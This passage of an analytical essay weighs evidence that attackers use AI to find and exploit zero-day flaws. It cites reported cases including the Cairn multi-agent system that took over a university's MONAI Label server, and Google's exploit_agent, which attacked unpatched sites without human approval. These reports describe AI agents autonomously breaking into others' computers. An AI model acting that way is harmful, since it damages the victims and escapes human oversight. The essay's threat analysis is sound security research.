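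Cheap discovery would also remove one reason spies hold back their zero-days. In the earlier invented example, each use of a zero-day carried a 20% chance of losing it, so a spy did better with common tools unless the target was worth more than about $2.2 million. If AI could quickly find a replacement for $20,000, each use would cost an average of $4,000, and the zero-day would be the better choice for any target worth more than about $9,000.

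Exploit prices seem to be falling. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that the security company XBOW had used a publicly available model to build a Chrome exploit in six days. The exploit combined three flaws, all of which Google has fixed, and the headline values it at $250,000. XBOW employs experts, so this shows that AI can save experts time, not that a beginner could do the same.

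Defenders can also find flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix flaws before releasing their software, but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. If software makers find and fix flaws sooner, each exploit will reach fewer victims, and an attacker may not get the 53 he needs.

### Whether attackers have started to switch

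Google's report in May described the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login factor. Google had high confidence that AI had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The program contained long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score, which are typical of AI-written code. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that language models are particularly good at spotting this type of flaw, in which a programmer has wrongly trusted something.

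The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google told the software's maker about it and may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably also got in the way. The case is therefore better evidence that the criminals intended to switch than that switching works.

In the attack on the Dutch institute, an AI agent used zero-days, but the institute hasn't established who or what found them. The agent also used an ordinary method, trying common passwords on many accounts, which spoiled another part of its attack.

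A case that Amazon described in November is better evidence. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found an exposed server running Cairn, an open-source system in which several AI agents work together to break into computers. The server held the operator's instructions and a record of the agents' actions, so Amazon didn't have to infer AI's role from the style of the code. The operator, who wrote in Chinese, was targeting universities in East Asia. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents exploited a flaw in a program called MONAI Label and took complete control of a university's server. The maker had not yet released a fixed version.

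Cairn also tried easier methods. One attempt, which included trying to exploit the well-known Log4Shell flaw, failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, Cairn spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked. If those attempts came first, Cairn used the new flaw as a fallback after easier attacks failed, as a defender of expert-skill proxies would predict.

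But the operator hadn't decided to look for a new flaw. He gave the agents some internet addresses and asked them to get access, and they chose each step themselves. An attacker who delegates this way doesn't need to know which techniques take expert skill, so his own abilities and habits are a poor guide to which ones he will use.

All three cases also involved fairly specialised software: an administration tool, a help-desk system and a program for medical images. Such programs presumably get far less scrutiny than Chrome or OpenBSD, so their flaws should be easier to find. A model that fails to find new flaws in a hardened browser could still find one in a program that a university runs. Flaw-finding tests should therefore include obscure software as well as the best-defended kind, or they will miss the easiest zero-days.

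Evidence also suggests that attackers still prefer known flaws. In November, Google described an AI system called exploit_agent that continuously compared old and new versions of website software to see what each update had fixed. It then wrote exploits and attacked sites that hadn't installed the update, all without human approval. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google thinks AI is more useful to attackers for this than for finding zero-days, because an update narrows the search to the few lines that changed, while finding a zero-day means searching a whole program. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* notes that the system's server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so its owner hadn't given up on guessing passwords either. Google's May report described a group called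 APT45 that sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them.

The number of zero-days that attackers use has risen, however. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that cites Tom's Hardware, reports 22 in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 11 for the year and 8 in 2025. Attackers often use several zero-days in one exploit, so months with 22 or more are more common than the one in about 440 that would be expected if zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month. The figures don't show how many of the flaws AI found. The same article says that the number of flaws disclosed and exploited nearly doubled between January and August, so attackers may be using more flaws of every kind without relying more heavily on zero-days.
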